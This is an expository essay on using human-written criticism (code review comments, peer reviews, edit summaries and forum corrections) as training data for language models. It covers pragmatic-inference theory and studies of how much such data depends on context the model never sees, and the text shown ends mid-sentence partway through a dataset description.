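# Training language models on criticism that was written for people

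## How a comment written for a person becomes training data

A large language model first learns to continue text from a very large general corpus. Its developers then train it further on examples of good answers, comparisons between better and worse answers, and scores for answers that the model itself produces. This later training needs judgements of quality, and people already write many such judgements to one another. For example, a programmer tells a colleague what is wrong with a code change, a scientist reviews a submitted paper, an editor queries a sentence, and a forum member corrects an answer.

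A critique here means a written judgement that points out a fault in a piece of work or a way to improve it. Its writer has a particular reader in mind, who usually knows things the critique leaves out, such as what the two of them discussed last week or how the rest of the program works. A model trained on the critique lacks this knowledge unless a developer supplies it. Whether such text can teach a model to behave well, judge work or write its own criticism depends a good deal on how much of the meaning remains when a model reads it instead of the intended person.

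### Who writes to whom

In most professional software teams, a second programmer reviews a change before it joins the shared code. The author submits the change as a pull request. The reviewer reads a diff, which shows the lines added and removed, and comments on particular lines. The author replies and revises, and the two repeat this until someone accepts or closes the request. Reviewers can also vote on a change (*A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review*, 2021), so a single review may produce both written comments and a vote.

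Reviewers look for defects, but they also use review to spread knowledge of the code and share responsibility for it, so many of their comments don't report defects. *The End of Code Review* (2026) cites research by Bacchelli and Bird in which style corrections, minor improvements and questions about intent dominated the comments. The paper argues for replacing human inspection with coding agents, and emphasizing what human reviewers miss helps that argument, but Bacchelli and Bird's finding predates the dispute.

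Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company and found that the median respondent spent six to ten hours a week on code review. Some reviewers said they now felt freer to nitpick, or to skip the work of getting the tone right, because code authors often handle review comments through an AI agent. A comment from 2026 may therefore differ in manner from a 2019 comment about the same fault.

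A peer reviewer writes both for the people deciding whether to accept a paper and for the paper's authors. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference, is a useful example because its reviews are public. In its reviewer guide, ICLR explains that the area chairs, who oversee the decisions, rely on the reviews, and that reviews should also help authors improve their work whether or not it is accepted. It asks reviewers for a summary, strong and weak points, a recommendation with one or two key reasons, questions for the authors, and further suggestions that need not bear on the decision. One review therefore contains many review points, or self-contained criticisms, some far more important than others. Authors reply in a rebuttal, and reviewers may change their recommendation after reading it.

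ICLR (2026) counted 76,139 reviews by 18,054 reviewers for its 2026 conference. Other venues publish reviews too. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026), a study of how alike peer reviews have become, draws on NeurIPS and ICML, two other machine-learning conferences, and on open journals such as F1000Research. Anyone who collects the 2026 ICLR reviews may get opinions that the reviewers later revised, because the organisers reset all the reviews to their state at the start of the discussion phase.

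Editorial notes are shorter. An editor's note to an author is often written in the manuscript's margin, and often just says to cut or check something. On Wikipedia, a contributor explains a change in an edit summary, a line for whoever later looks through the page's history. Sometimes the edit itself expresses more of the judgement than the words do. For example, reverting a change shows that the editor thinks the earlier version was better.

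On question-and-answer sites such as Stack Exchange and discussion sites such as Reddit, a correction is addressed to the person who posted the faulty answer. Its writer also has in mind strangers who will arrive later with the same problem, so it tends to be more explicit than a remark between colleagues. Readers also vote, and the site uses the votes to sort the page. The votes don't include reasons, and a reader may have voted for an answer because it was correct, funny, or near the top.

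### Found and elicited critiques

All four sources provide found critiques, which people wrote for human readers as part of ordinary work and someone later collected as data. The alternative is an elicited critique, which an annotator writes on request, knowing it will train or test a model.

In two related projects from 2023, annotators wrote criticism for training models. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) asked annotators to name the single most important shortcoming of a model's summary of a Reddit post. Their training set had 5,000 posts, and collection and human evaluation together cost $40,000. In *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback*, Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2023) had annotators explain what was wrong with short Python programs and then repair them. Each sample took 27 minutes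 on average and cost $23, and the finished dataset had 195 samples. In one sample, the annotator points out that the program adds up the three smallest numbers in a list when the task asks for the three smallest positive ones, and that it must ignore zero and negatives. The annotator and the reader had no shared history to rely on, but anyone with the task and the program could act on this comment.

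Found critiques are available in much larger quantities than critiques written for training. One widely used collection of code review comments has 117,739 training examples, according to Centellas-Claros, Pakarati-Cofre and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training Data for Generating Code Review Comments*. At $23 each, that many would cost about $2.7 million, although the $23 also paid for a repaired program. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, built comparisons from Stack Exchange, Reddit and reverted Wikipedia edits. They estimated the size of such datasets in the millions of pairs, compared with thousands or tens of thousands for purpose-made ones.

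Expertise is the other attraction. A reviewer who knows the codebase and will have to deal with any bug they miss has reasons to read carefully that a hired annotator lacks. When Askell and colleagues paid contractors to compare models of different sizes, the ratings hardly separated a model with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) from one with 52 billion. They blamed thin instructions and an incentive to finish quickly, rather than concluding that the two models were equally good.

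Cost has since become a weaker reason to collect found critiques, because a model can now supply the feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook revised through 2026, puts one human preference label at about $1 to more than $10 and one from an AI model at less than a cent. Found critiques are already written, but cleaning them still costs money. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is noisier but less biased than model-made data. If that holds for critiques as well as for preference labels, the better reason to collect found critiques is that their errors are not a model's errors, though this applies only to the extent that people wrote them.

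### Four routes from critique to training signal

The most direct way to use a critique is to train a model to imitate it. In supervised fine-tuning, a developer gives the model an input and an example output, and adjusts the model to assign a higher probability to each successive piece of that output. For code review, the input is usually a diff, or just one block of it, and the output is the reviewer's comment. The result is a critic model, which writes critiques. Centellas-Claros and colleagues object that this set-up assumes that the input is enough to work out what the reviewer meant and that every comment is worth reproducing. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), a test of code-reviewing agents, makes a related criticism of earlier datasets, which pair one change with one reference comment or revision and omit the rest of the pull request.

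A developer can instead pair the critique with the revised work. The input is the original and the critique, and the output is the later version, so the model learns to act on criticism. Chen and colleagues trained a model this way and had it repair more programs using human feedback. They then fine-tuned the original model on the repairs that passed automatic tests, which raised the share of problems it solved at the first attempt by ten percentage points. Before this training, their model repaired 2.0% of programs at the first attempt when given relevant feedback and 0.4% when given feedback on a different program. Both rates are very low, but the gap suggests that the model was using the content of the feedback and not just benefiting from a second try. Found data uses the author's next version in place of an annotator's repair, and nobody has told the author to change only what the critique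 asked for.

Votes and scores lead to a different kind of training. From them a developer can make a preference pair: two responses to the same prompt, with a label for the better one. Many such pairs train a reward model, which takes a piece of text and returns a single number r as its score. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

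If answer A scores one point more than answer B, the formula gives a probability of about 0.73 that a judge prefers A. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The probability depends only on the gap between the scores, so scores of 2 and 1 give the same 0.73 as scores of 102 and 101. A high score therefore means only that raters tend to prefer the text to the ones they compared it with, not that the text is good.

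Comparisons contain information about what not to do, which imitation discards. Askell and colleagues tested imitation and preference training on the same tasks. Preference training did much better where quality comes in degrees, as with summaries, and about as well as imitation where an answer is either right or wrong, as with code that is judged by tests.

The remaining route uses the critique as a reference. In reinforcement learning, the model's own outputs are scored, and training adjusts the model towards those that scored higher. The score can come from a reward model or from a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria that a second model checks one by one. Lambert reproduces instructions for having a model turn a question and a reference answer into a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria, with negative weights for common mistakes. A found critique can serve as the reference, so that if the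 human reviewer spotted a missing control experiment, a generated review earns points for spotting it too. *ActReview* (2026) combines rubric rewards with data from public exchanges of reviews and rebuttals, and keeps 15,819 of 20,010 papers after filtering for usable concerns and responses. *Leveraging Reward Models for Guiding Code Review Comment Generation* (2025) applies reinforcement learning to comments on code.

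### One invented comment, four losses

In this invented example, two programmers maintain a tool that reads configuration files. In March they argue about the parser, the part that interprets a file's text, and agree that it should raise an error on empty input instead of returning an empty list. In May one of them submits a change to the part that loads the files. The other comments beside a line that returns an empty list, "same problem here, see what we agreed for the parser". The author understands at once, makes the loader raise an error, renames a variable while the file is open, and gets approval.

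As a message to its addressee the comment is hard to fault. It is short, and it produced the right change.

Suppose a developer trains a model to imitate the comment, with the diff from May as the input and the comment as the target. Nothing in the diff mentions March, so even a highly skilled model could not derive the comment's reference to March from it. The model can learn that reviewers sometimes say this sort of thing. Later, it may refer a team that has never discussed its parser to an agreement that does not exist. Centellas-Claros and colleagues describe the general effect as learning to guess a review instead of inferring it.

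Pairing the comment with the revision preserves more information, because the new code shows what the agreement required. The reason for the agreement is still missing, so a model could conclude that empty lists are always a fault, which would be wrong for a team that had agreed to allow them. It might also conclude that "same problem here" is a request to rename a variable.

For the preference route, the developer labels the approved version as better than the original. That label is correct, but it doesn't use the comment's words. A reward model trained on this pair alone therefore gets no information about whether the approval came from fixing the error or renaming the variable.

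When the comment is used as a reference for grading, a good answer can score badly. Suppose the model being trained writes a clear review explaining that the loader hides empty files and should raise an error. The grader has only the human comment to compare it with, and because that comment doesn't mention empty files, the grader may give the review no credit. A vague remark about a recurring problem would match better. Lambert's instructions require every criterion to be intelligible without outside information, and nobody could write such a criterion here without the discussion from March. Finding that discussion would fix the grading, but if the model is still given only the diff, it would be rewarded for happening to guess the team's convention.

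The comment is a deliberately hard case, and many real comments are self-explanatory. Centellas-Claros and colleagues judged 48% of a sample of real pairs unsuitable for training, and missing context was only one of several reasons. The first thing to check in any collection is therefore whether the context a critique relies on is in the data or can be recovered. If it is, the next is whether the text suits a reader who is not a colleague and may need explanation that a colleague would not.

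Two further questions concern provenance, the record of who or what wrote a text, when, and under what terms. The first is who or what wrote the comment. A human name on a review does not settle this, because reviewers may use language models, and ICLR now requires them to disclose it. The second is whether a developer may use the comment, given that the reviewer agreed to help an author or a conference and perhaps never thought about training. The last question is about transfer, meaning improvement on tasks or kinds of text that the training data did not contain. A model that gets better at predicting comments on Java code may have learned something about criticism, or only about comments on Java code.

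## Theory and laboratory studies of learning from words meant for someone else

Speakers design each utterance for specific listeners, and those listeners rely on this to interpret it. Clark and Murphy (1982), in *Audience Design in Meaning and Reference*, called this property audience design. The invented review comment "same problem here" depends on audience design. Later researchers expressed the idea in equations, and some worked out what happens when a learner is wrong about whom the speaker was trying to help.

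### Rational Speech Acts

The Rational Speech Acts model is an account of how listeners get more from a sentence than its dictionary meaning. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) sets it out in three steps, where u is an utterance and w is a possible state of the world.

A literal listener, L0, knows only what words conventionally mean, and keeps every state in which the utterance is true:

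L0(w | u) ∝ 1 if u is true in w, and 0 if it is not.

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the listener divides by the total to make the probabilities add up to one. A speaker, S1, wants this literal listener to end up believing the truth, and tends to choose the words that give the true state the highest probability:

S1(u | w) ∝ exp(β · ln L0(w | u)).

The number β measures how reliably the speaker picks the best option. At zero the speaker chooses at random. Finally, a pragmatic listener, L1, works backwards from the speaker's choice to the states that would have led to it, starting from a prior belief P(w):

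L1(w | u) ∝ S1(u | w) · P(w).

In the standard example, Alice tells Bob "I ate some of the cookies". Suppose there were three cookies and Alice ate one, two or three of them, with equal probability. Suppose also that β is 1 and the only words available are "some" and "all". "Some" is literally true of all three numbers, so the literal listener gives each a probability of 1/3. "All" is true only of three, so the literal listener gives three a probability of 1. If Alice ate all three, she says "some" with probability (1/3) / (1/3 + 1) = 1/4, because "all" would have been more informative. If she ate one or two, "some" is the only true option. Bob therefore weights the three possibilities 1, 1 and 1/4, and the probability that Alice ate all the cookies falls from 1/3 to 1/9. If β is 3 instead, it falls to 1/57.

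Bob's conclusion rests on what Alice could have told him and didn't, so it depends on how well he understands what she was trying to do. Suppose she was instead answering a doctor who had asked whether she had eaten anything sweet that morning. "Some" would have been a complete answer, whether or not any cookies were left. An eavesdropper who reasoned like Bob would be too confident that some remained.

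### Mistaking someone for your teacher

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked whether it is worse to mistake a teacher for someone who isn't teaching, or the reverse. In their setting, a robot learns from a person's behaviour what the person wants, represented as a reward function that gives a number to each action the robot might take. The person and the robot receive the same reward, so both gain if the robot learns well.

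A literal human, H0, just pursues the goal. A literal robot, R0, makes the best possible use of the behaviour on the assumption that the human is literal. A pedagogic human, H1, behaves so as to inform the literal robot, and a pedagogic robot, R1, assumes that the human is doing this. If U(H, R) is the payoff that a human and a robot get together, then

U(H1, R1) ≥ U(H1, R0) ≥ U(H0, R0) ≥ U(H0, R1).

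The proof takes one step for each inequality. R1 is by definition the best response to H1, so R0 can't do better with that human. H1 is by definition at least as good a partner for R0 as H0, although H1 needn't be a perfect teacher. R0 is the best response to H0, so R1 can't do better with a literal human. So a literal robot with a pedagogic human always does at least as well as a pedagogic robot with a literal human. This holds for any game with a shared payoff, but the ranking doesn't show how large the differences are, and in some games all four payoffs could be equal.

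Milli and Dragan illustrate the error with a robot that knows it may walk on the pavement but doesn't know whether it may walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to use either, while a pedagogic person walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot starts from even odds and sees someone keep to the pavement. If it assumes the person is literal, it lowers the probability that grass is allowed to one in three. If it assumes the person is pedagogic, it lowers the probability to zero, because a teacher would have used the grass. That inference is far too strong if the person was only walking home. The opposite mistake, treating a pedagogic person as literal, leads to an inference that is too weak, which more evidence can correct.

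Milli and Dragan then tested the ranking by counting how often each robot picked the correct reward function. They used data from an earlier experiment in which 60 participants moved through a grid towards a goal worth ten points. The tiles on the way came in three colours, and each colour was either safe or carried a two-point penalty, so there were eight possible reward functions. In the literal condition, participants earned points only for their own moves. In the pedagogic condition, the experimenters told participants that another person would learn from their demonstration, and that this learner's points would add to their own bonus.

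As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with literal people than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. The theory also predicted that the pedagogic robot would have a clear advantage when people were trying to teach, but it did slightly worse than the literal one, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. One reason is that only 70% of the people in the teaching condition fitted the pedagogic model better than the literal one. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mix of people, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90% and the literal robot's hardly changed. That drop is too small to fully explain the result, and they attribute the rest to unknown ways that real people differ from the model.

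They also prove that a model that predicts behaviour better can be worse at inferring what caused it. In their counterexample, one model gives the observed signals four times the probability that a second model does. But it treats an ambiguous signal as equally likely under two hidden causes, when in the data one cause produced it twice as often as the other. A critic model trained to reproduce review comments could likewise get better at predicting them without getting better at inferring what the reviewers thought of the code.

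The last step of the proof applies to found critiques, because the best reader of any writer is one with a correct account of what that writer was doing. The direction of the error probably carries over too. A learner that treats a review as a lesson addressed to itself will read too much into what the reviewer chose to mention.

The middle step fails because it needs a human who has adapted to the robot. A reviewer is a teacher, but one who has adapted to the person who wrote the code, and the theorem doesn't cover a third party who reads the exchange later. It therefore doesn't guarantee that a literal reading is safe. Taken literally, "same problem here" contains almost no information, and a model might learn more from watching the reviewer silently fix the code.

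### How far a remark is supposed to reach

Reviewers also have some idea, usually unstated, of how widely their advice applies. Sumers and colleagues represent this by a horizon, H, which is the number of decisions the speaker expects the listener to make using the advice. In their experiment a guide advises tourists who are picking mushrooms. The mushrooms differ in colour and texture, each of which adds to or subtracts from their value, and the guide can see only the first patch that a tourist will visit. The guide can give an instruction, such as to take the spotted green mushroom, or a description, such as that spots are worth +1. The guide's aim is to maximise

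U = (1/H) · U_present + (1 − 1/H) · U_future,

where U_present is the tourist's expected reward in the visible patch and U_future is the average over possible unseen ones. When H is 1, only the visible patch counts. When H is 4, it gets a quarter of the weight. Instructions do best at short horizons, but they generalise poorly, because a tourist who can't find the named mushroom has to pick at random.

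The 99 participants mostly behaved as the model predicts. They preferred instructions for tourists visiting a single patch, and descriptions for those going on to others. Sumers and colleagues then gave all 2,772 messages to several artificial listeners and measured the average reward each listener would earn across possible patches.

| Listener | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Takes the message literally | 0.79 |
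| Always assumes a horizon of 1 | 0.83 |
| Always assumes a horizon of 4 | 0.91 |
| Knows the true horizon | 0.93 |
| Infers the horizon from the message | 0.94 |

Assuming too long a horizon did no apparent harm here, but the guides' horizons were a mixture of one, two and four, so a listener that assumed four was often right or close. In simulations for a companion paper, *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022), the speaker had a horizon of one, and listeners that assumed a longer one overgeneralised and did worse than a literal listener.

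A comment on one line of code can resemble the simulated case. A reviewer might write "use a plain list here" beside code that handles three items. A learner that assumes a long horizon may conclude that plain lists are better in general, and later recommend one for searching a million records, where it would be slow. The best listener in the mushroom experiment avoided this kind of error by treating the type of message as evidence about the horizon. A similar approach might work for code review, since "here" suggests a narrow remark and "we never log passwords" suggests a general rule. But a reviewer has no reason to include such clues if the code's author already knows how broadly the comment applies.

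The mushroom guides chose their messages from menus. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) used free text, in a game where a user with hidden preferences tells an assistant which flight to book. Asking for "the JetBlue flight" picks out one flight, but it also suggests that the user cares more about the airline than the price. The paper's model of the speaker gives weight α to getting the present choice right and 1 − α to describing general preferences. It was 12% more accurate, in relative terms, than models that treat the message only as a description of an action.

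That is better evidence that the approach can work with ordinary language than the menus provide. But the users earned points when the assistant chose correctly in later rounds, so they had a reason to reveal their general preferences to it. A reviewer who only wants to improve one change has less reason to reveal theirs.

### What silence means

A learner also has to decide what to make of the code that nobody commented on. Suppose that 20% of changes are defective, and that reviewers flag 40% of the defective ones and 5% of the sound ones. These figures are invented, but the calculation works for any others:

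P(defective | no comment) = (0.20 × 0.60) / (0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.95) = 0.12 / 0.88 ≈ 13.6%.

Silence is weak evidence that the code is sound, because it lowers the probability of a defect only from 20% to 13.6%. A learner that assumes reviewers flag every defect would infer a probability of zero. Of 1,000 changes, 200 would be defective and 120 of those would have no comment, so a developer who labelled all uncommented changes as good would mislabel most of the defective ones. A comment is much stronger evidence, since two-thirds of the commented changes would be defective.

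If reviewers caught 90% of defects instead of 40%, an uncommented change would be defective only 2.6% of the time. How strongly silence suggests that a change is sound therefore depends on the share of defects reviewers flag. A developer can't work out that share from the comments alone and would need another record of which changes were defective, such as later bug reports. The share will also vary with the kind of fault. A reviewer may not mention a problem the author already knows about, so silence on that point is almost no evidence that the problem is absent.

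In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) built a "pragmatic" learner for a game in which a teacher who can see the value of each object sends messages to a learner that collects coloured shapes. The pragmatic learner assumes that teachers mention what matters, so it treats features that a message leaves out as not useful for making decisions. After each message, it updates its estimates for the features mentioned and then lowers its estimates for all the others. It also treats a message with no explicit judgement, such as "pink circles", as praise.

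With live teachers, the pragmatic learner averaged 42.8% of the maximum score, compared with 34.7% for a literal learner. Human learners averaged 44.3%, though they had the advantage of seeing their scores. Together, the silence and praise rules clearly helped, but the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

The silence rule makes sense in this game because there are few features and the teacher is talking to the learner, so the teacher has good reason to mention any shape that is valuable. But a code reviewer has many things to check, may miss most of the defects, and may leave out others because the author needs no reminder of them. A model that applied the same rule to reviews could learn that security is unimportant because a reviewer missed a security hole.

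### The options the critic had

Both silence and wording are choices, and a choice is hard to interpret without knowing the alternatives. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, describe many kinds of human feedback as a choice c from a set of options C. A function ψ links each option to the robot behaviour that it stands for, and r gives the reward of that behaviour:

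P(c | r, C) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′))), with the sum running over every option c′ in C.

When there are two options and β is 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula used to train reward models. For language, it is equivalent to Rational Speech Acts.

The set C is often hidden from the learner. For example, when someone switches a robot off, Jeon and colleagues assume that the person's options were to switch it off or do nothing. Under that assumption, switching it off is evidence that stopping was better than carrying on, but not that stopping was the best thing the robot could have done. They warn that a learner that assumes the wrong set of options may infer a worse reward function.

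The same problem arises when a reviewer approves a code change. Suppose the reviewer can either approve a passable change, worth 1, or ask for another round of revisions, worth 0 because of the delay. With β at 1, the reviewer approves 73% of the time. Now suppose a learner wrongly believes that the reviewer could just as easily have had a polished rewrite, worth 3. It would expect approval only 11% of the time. When it sees the approval, it will tend to overestimate the quality of the code.

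People also choose which kind of feedback to give, which Jeon and colleagues call a meta-choice. A reviewer who criticizes a change but approves it could have blocked it, so they presumably didn't think the problem was serious enough to do so. A dataset that keeps the comment but not the decision loses this information about severity.

### Addressees and overhearers

Most of the learners described so far were addressees, the people or programs that the speaker was trying to help. In 1989 the psychologists Schober and Clark compared addressees with overhearers. Speakers described abstract figures for a partner to identify, and overhearers tried to identify them from a recording of the conversation. The overhearers heard the same words but were less accurate. Those who heard the conversation from the beginning did better than those who joined at the third round, when the partners had already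 settled on their own expressions for the figures. A model trained on a dataset that begins halfway through a project is in much the same position as the overhearers who joined late.

Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) treat this difference between partners and overhearers as a confirmed prediction of a theory in which speaker and listener establish a reference together. A listener who isn't sure can ask "you mean the small metal thing shaped like an L?" and the speaker can confirm or try again. An overhearer can't ask, and has to rely on whatever was enough for the partner. In later studies of this kind, overhearers did worse than partners but still far better than chance, so they understood a good deal of what was meant.

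Madureira and Schlangen (2024), in *It Couldn't Help But Overhear*, argue that models trained on recorded dialogue are overhearers by design. They ran a small pilot with dialogues from a game in which one player describes a scene and another rebuilds it from clip art. Three annotators read the dialogue up to a certain point, saw the partly rebuilt scene, and decided whether to ask for clarification. The original player had asked in half of the 90 cases.

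The annotators' decisions matched the original player's with an average F1 score of 0.51, while tossing a coin would have scored about 0.50 on this sample. F1 combines the share of predicted requests that were correct with the share of real requests that the annotators found. But the annotators barely agreed with one another either, so overhearing may not be the main cause of the low score. People differ in when they ask for help. This is a problem for imitation in any case, because the data contains only what one person asked, leaving out other reasonable questions.

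The 2020 shape-collecting game comes closer to a direct comparison for artificial learners. Sumers and colleagues tested their learners with live teachers and on replayed messages that teachers had written for human learners. The replays included what the human learner had done, so messages such as "good job" still made sense. The pragmatic learner scored 42.8% with live teachers and 38.2% on the replays, and the literal learner scored 34.7% and 30.6%, respectively.

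The overall effect of live teaching was not statistically significant, but learners with live teachers improved faster over successive rounds, as expected if the teachers were responding to the learners' mistakes. The two sets of teachers also came from different recruitment sites, which makes the comparison less reliable. Still, the pragmatic learner did better than the literal one even on messages written for someone else. This is evidence against always reading found critiques literally, at least where the record includes what the critic was reacting to.

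### Does this matter for large language models?

The main objection to these studies is that the experiments are tiny. They involve eight reward functions, or nine kinds of mushroom, and the only pretrained language model among the learners is BERT, used by Lin and colleagues, which is very small by current standards. Large language models are trained on vast amounts of text that people wrote to each other, including letters, mailing lists and forum threads. Predicting such text well requires some grasp of how writers adapt to their readers. A large model may therefore recognise that a comment is narrow, or discount a reviewer's silence, without a built-in theory of speakers.

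This objection seems right about the size of the effects, since the mushroom experiment can't show how much a current model loses by reading someone else's code review. But some of the theory is about the data, and it applies however good the reader is. If two different agreements between colleagues would have led to the same diff and comment, then by Bayes' rule, reading the diff and comment doesn't change the relative odds of the two agreements. A large model knows what most teams do, so it can start from better odds and will guess correctly more often. It will still tend to be wrong about teams with unusual conventions unless a developer supplies the missing discussion. The flagging rate poses a similar problem, because a model may know that reviewers miss things without knowing how often these reviewers did.

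## Hand inspection of code review comments and peer reviews

Reading a sample of critiques is the simplest way to find out how often they rely on missing context. Several research groups have done this, and their counts differ widely, largely because the groups planned to use the text for different purposes.

### Reading code review comments

Centellas-Claros and colleagues drew 383 pairs at random from the 117,739 training examples in the widely used collection. Each pair is a piece of a diff and a reviewer's comment on it. Two postgraduate researchers in software engineering read every pair independently and decided whether the comment was actionable feedback that a model could be expected to write from the diff alone. After discussing their disagreements, they judged 184 pairs (48%) unsuitable. The sample size implies a range of about 43% to 53% for the whole collection.

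Before the discussion, the raters' agreement was 0.758 on a measure called Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of items on which the raters agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If each rater called about half of the pairs unsuitable, chance agreement would be 50%, so a kappa of 0.758 means that they agreed on about 88% of them. Two trained people can therefore apply this standard fairly consistently.

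The researchers then sorted the unsuitable pairs by their main problem. The examples in this table are invented.

| Problem | Subcategory | Pairs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for no change (98) | Inquiry | 56 | "Does this run on every request?" |
| | Remark | 32 | "I ran into this in the old version too." |
| | Comment on the pull request | 9 | "This one touches a lot of files." |
| | Chit-chat | 1 | "Enjoy your holiday!" |
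| Depends on unseen context (61) | Impossible to infer from the diff | 44 | "Use our own date helper here." |
| | Other line in the same file | 14 | "The function above already does this." |
| | Another change in the same commit | 1 | "Rename this to match the settings file." |
| | Earlier comment | 1 | "Same as my last comment." |
| | Broken link | 1 | "This link is dead." |
| Unclear (25) | Unclear intent | 20 | "Hmm, the names." |
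| | Unsure whether there is a problem | 5 | "This might break something, not sure." |

An explicit reference to an earlier comment made only one comment in the sample unsuitable. Reviewers far more often relied on background knowledge without mentioning it, as in "Use our own date helper here". Searching the collection for phrases such as "see above" would therefore miss most of the comments that depend on context.

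Centellas-Claros and colleagues argue that these comments are mostly a legitimate part of code review and that calling them noise is misleading. Reviewers ask questions, coordinate work and acknowledge what others have done. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) make a similar point in *DeepCRCEval* about a real comment, "why do we need this". Between people, it starts a conversation in which the code's author can explain or ask what the reviewer means. A model that writes one comment and stops never gets the answer, so on this view the main fault is in the training task, not the comments.

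The argument is convincing for questions and for comments that depend on context. It is less convincing for the 25 unclear comments, because a comment like "Hmm, the names" might also have puzzled the person it was written for.

It also affects what a developer should do about the problem. Deleting a comment makes sense if it is worthless, but some of these only need more input. The repository and the discussion thread should contain what is missing for the 14 comments about other lines, the one about another change and the one about an earlier comment. The 44 comments in the largest context group are harder to assess, because some may depend on other files and some on knowledge that nobody wrote down.

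The inquiries are the least certain part of the count. In *CodeReviewQA*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a reviewer who asked whether it would "make sense to have versions" of some tests for both values of a setting. They read this as a request to add the tests. Centellas-Claros and colleagues meant to count only questions that don't suggest a change, but a rater who sees only the diff can't always distinguish a real question from a polite request. Seeing what the code's author did next would often resolve the ambiguity. Even if all 56 inquiries were requests, 128 of the 383 pairs, or a third, would still be unsuitable.

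### Why the counts differ

Lu and colleagues inspected 100 comments from the same collection and 100 from another, which contains only Java code. They judged that 54% of the comments from the shared collection needed context from outside the code shown. Centellas-Claros and colleagues put only 16% of their sample in that group.

Part of the gap arises because Centellas-Claros and colleagues gave each comment one label, so a question that also depended on other files may have counted only as a question. But they found only 48% of pairs unsuitable for any reason, so Lu and colleagues were probably also stricter about context. Sampling error, which is about ten percentage points either way for 100 comments, may also contribute. The raters also had to judge when a comment needed more code, since more code nearly always helps a reader understand a comment.

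Lu and colleagues also found that 46% of the comments in the shared collection were questions. Only 8% passed all their tests for quality, purpose, tone and context, and only 3% did in the Java collection.

*CodeReviewQA* kept just 13% of the examples it considered, but its purpose was to test whether models can revise code as a reviewer asks. It removed comments that were unclear or that the code's author had ignored, as well as comments that spelled out the replacement code, which a programmer would probably have found very helpful. *CodeFuse-CR-Bench* (2025), a test of models that write reviews, treats requests for tests or documentation as noise because they don't lead to changes in the code under review. A team that wants a model to notice missing tests should keep those comments.

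Centellas-Claros and colleagues cite earlier noise estimates of 38% and 25%, both lower than their own. Each percentage measures how well a set of comments suits a particular use, so a developer can't simply treat it as the share of bad comments in the data.

### Language models as filters

Reading all 117,739 pairs by hand would take a very long time, so Centellas-Claros and colleagues tested whether a language model could pick out the suitable ones. They used OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini with three sets of instructions, the longest of which included their taxonomy. They gave the models either the comment alone or the comment with its diff.

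The best F1 scores on the 383 pairs were 0.65 for finding suitable pairs (random labels scored 0.55) and 0.71 for finding unsuitable pairs (random labels scored 0.51). Adding the taxonomy made little difference. Showing the models the diff usually lowered the scores, which is strange because judging whether a comment goes beyond the diff requires reading it. The models may have been judging mainly by the wording of the comments.

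These modest scores somewhat overstate how well the models perform. A filter that accepted every pair would find all 199 suitable ones and be right 52% of the time, for an F1 score of 0.68, which is higher than the best model's 0.65.

The filter that scored 0.65 accepted 167 pairs and raised the share of suitable pairs from 52% to 71%, but it discarded 40% of the suitable ones. A stricter filter accepted only 45 pairs, of which 87% were suitable, and discarded four-fifths of the suitable ones. Applied to the whole collection, the stricter filter would keep roughly 14,000 pairs, which might be enough for some purposes.

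Both models are very old by the standards of late 2026, and a current model might do much better. The experiment supports the claim that a list of categories doesn't fix a weak filter more strongly than the claim that automatic filtering can't work.

### The several readers of a peer review

A comment on code is usually meant for the person who wrote the code, but a peer review is for both the authors and the people deciding on the paper. *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of automated reviewing, describes a further step in which a meta-review combines the reviewers' opinions into one summary for the area chair. The same sentence can serve different purposes for different readers. Authors would read "Test this on a second dataset" as an instruction, while an editor would read it as a sign that the paper may not be ready.

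*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the criteria of the journal *Nature*, which also mix these purposes. Some mainly concern the editor's decision, such as whether a flaw should prevent publication and whether the results will interest many people in the field. Others concern things authors can fix, such as an unclear abstract or an incomplete description of the method.

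In one review from Kim and colleagues' study, the reviewer called a paper on infrared detectors a minor advance over the authors' previous work. The reviewer doubted that it was enough for *Nature Communications* unless the authors also built scalable sensor arrays. This is a judgement about whether the paper suits that journal, and the same paper might suit a more specialised one. A model trained on the comment without knowing the journal could wrongly learn that the detector has a technical fault.

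Reviewers also judge different qualities. *PaperCritic* (Ryu, Cho and colleagues, 2026) separates soundness, interest and clarity, as a machine-learning journal does. A paper is sound if accurate and convincing evidence supports its claims. Ryu and colleagues consider interest and clarity more subjective, so they kept only criticisms about soundness in their dataset for training a reviewing model.

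### Labels for 23,215 review points

The dataset, PaperSound-23K, covers 989 papers submitted to ICLR between 2020 and 2023, and contains 23,215 review points. People wrote 62.4% of the points, and a language model, GPT-5.2, wrote the rest. Another model, GPT-5.4, then labelled each point by two tests:

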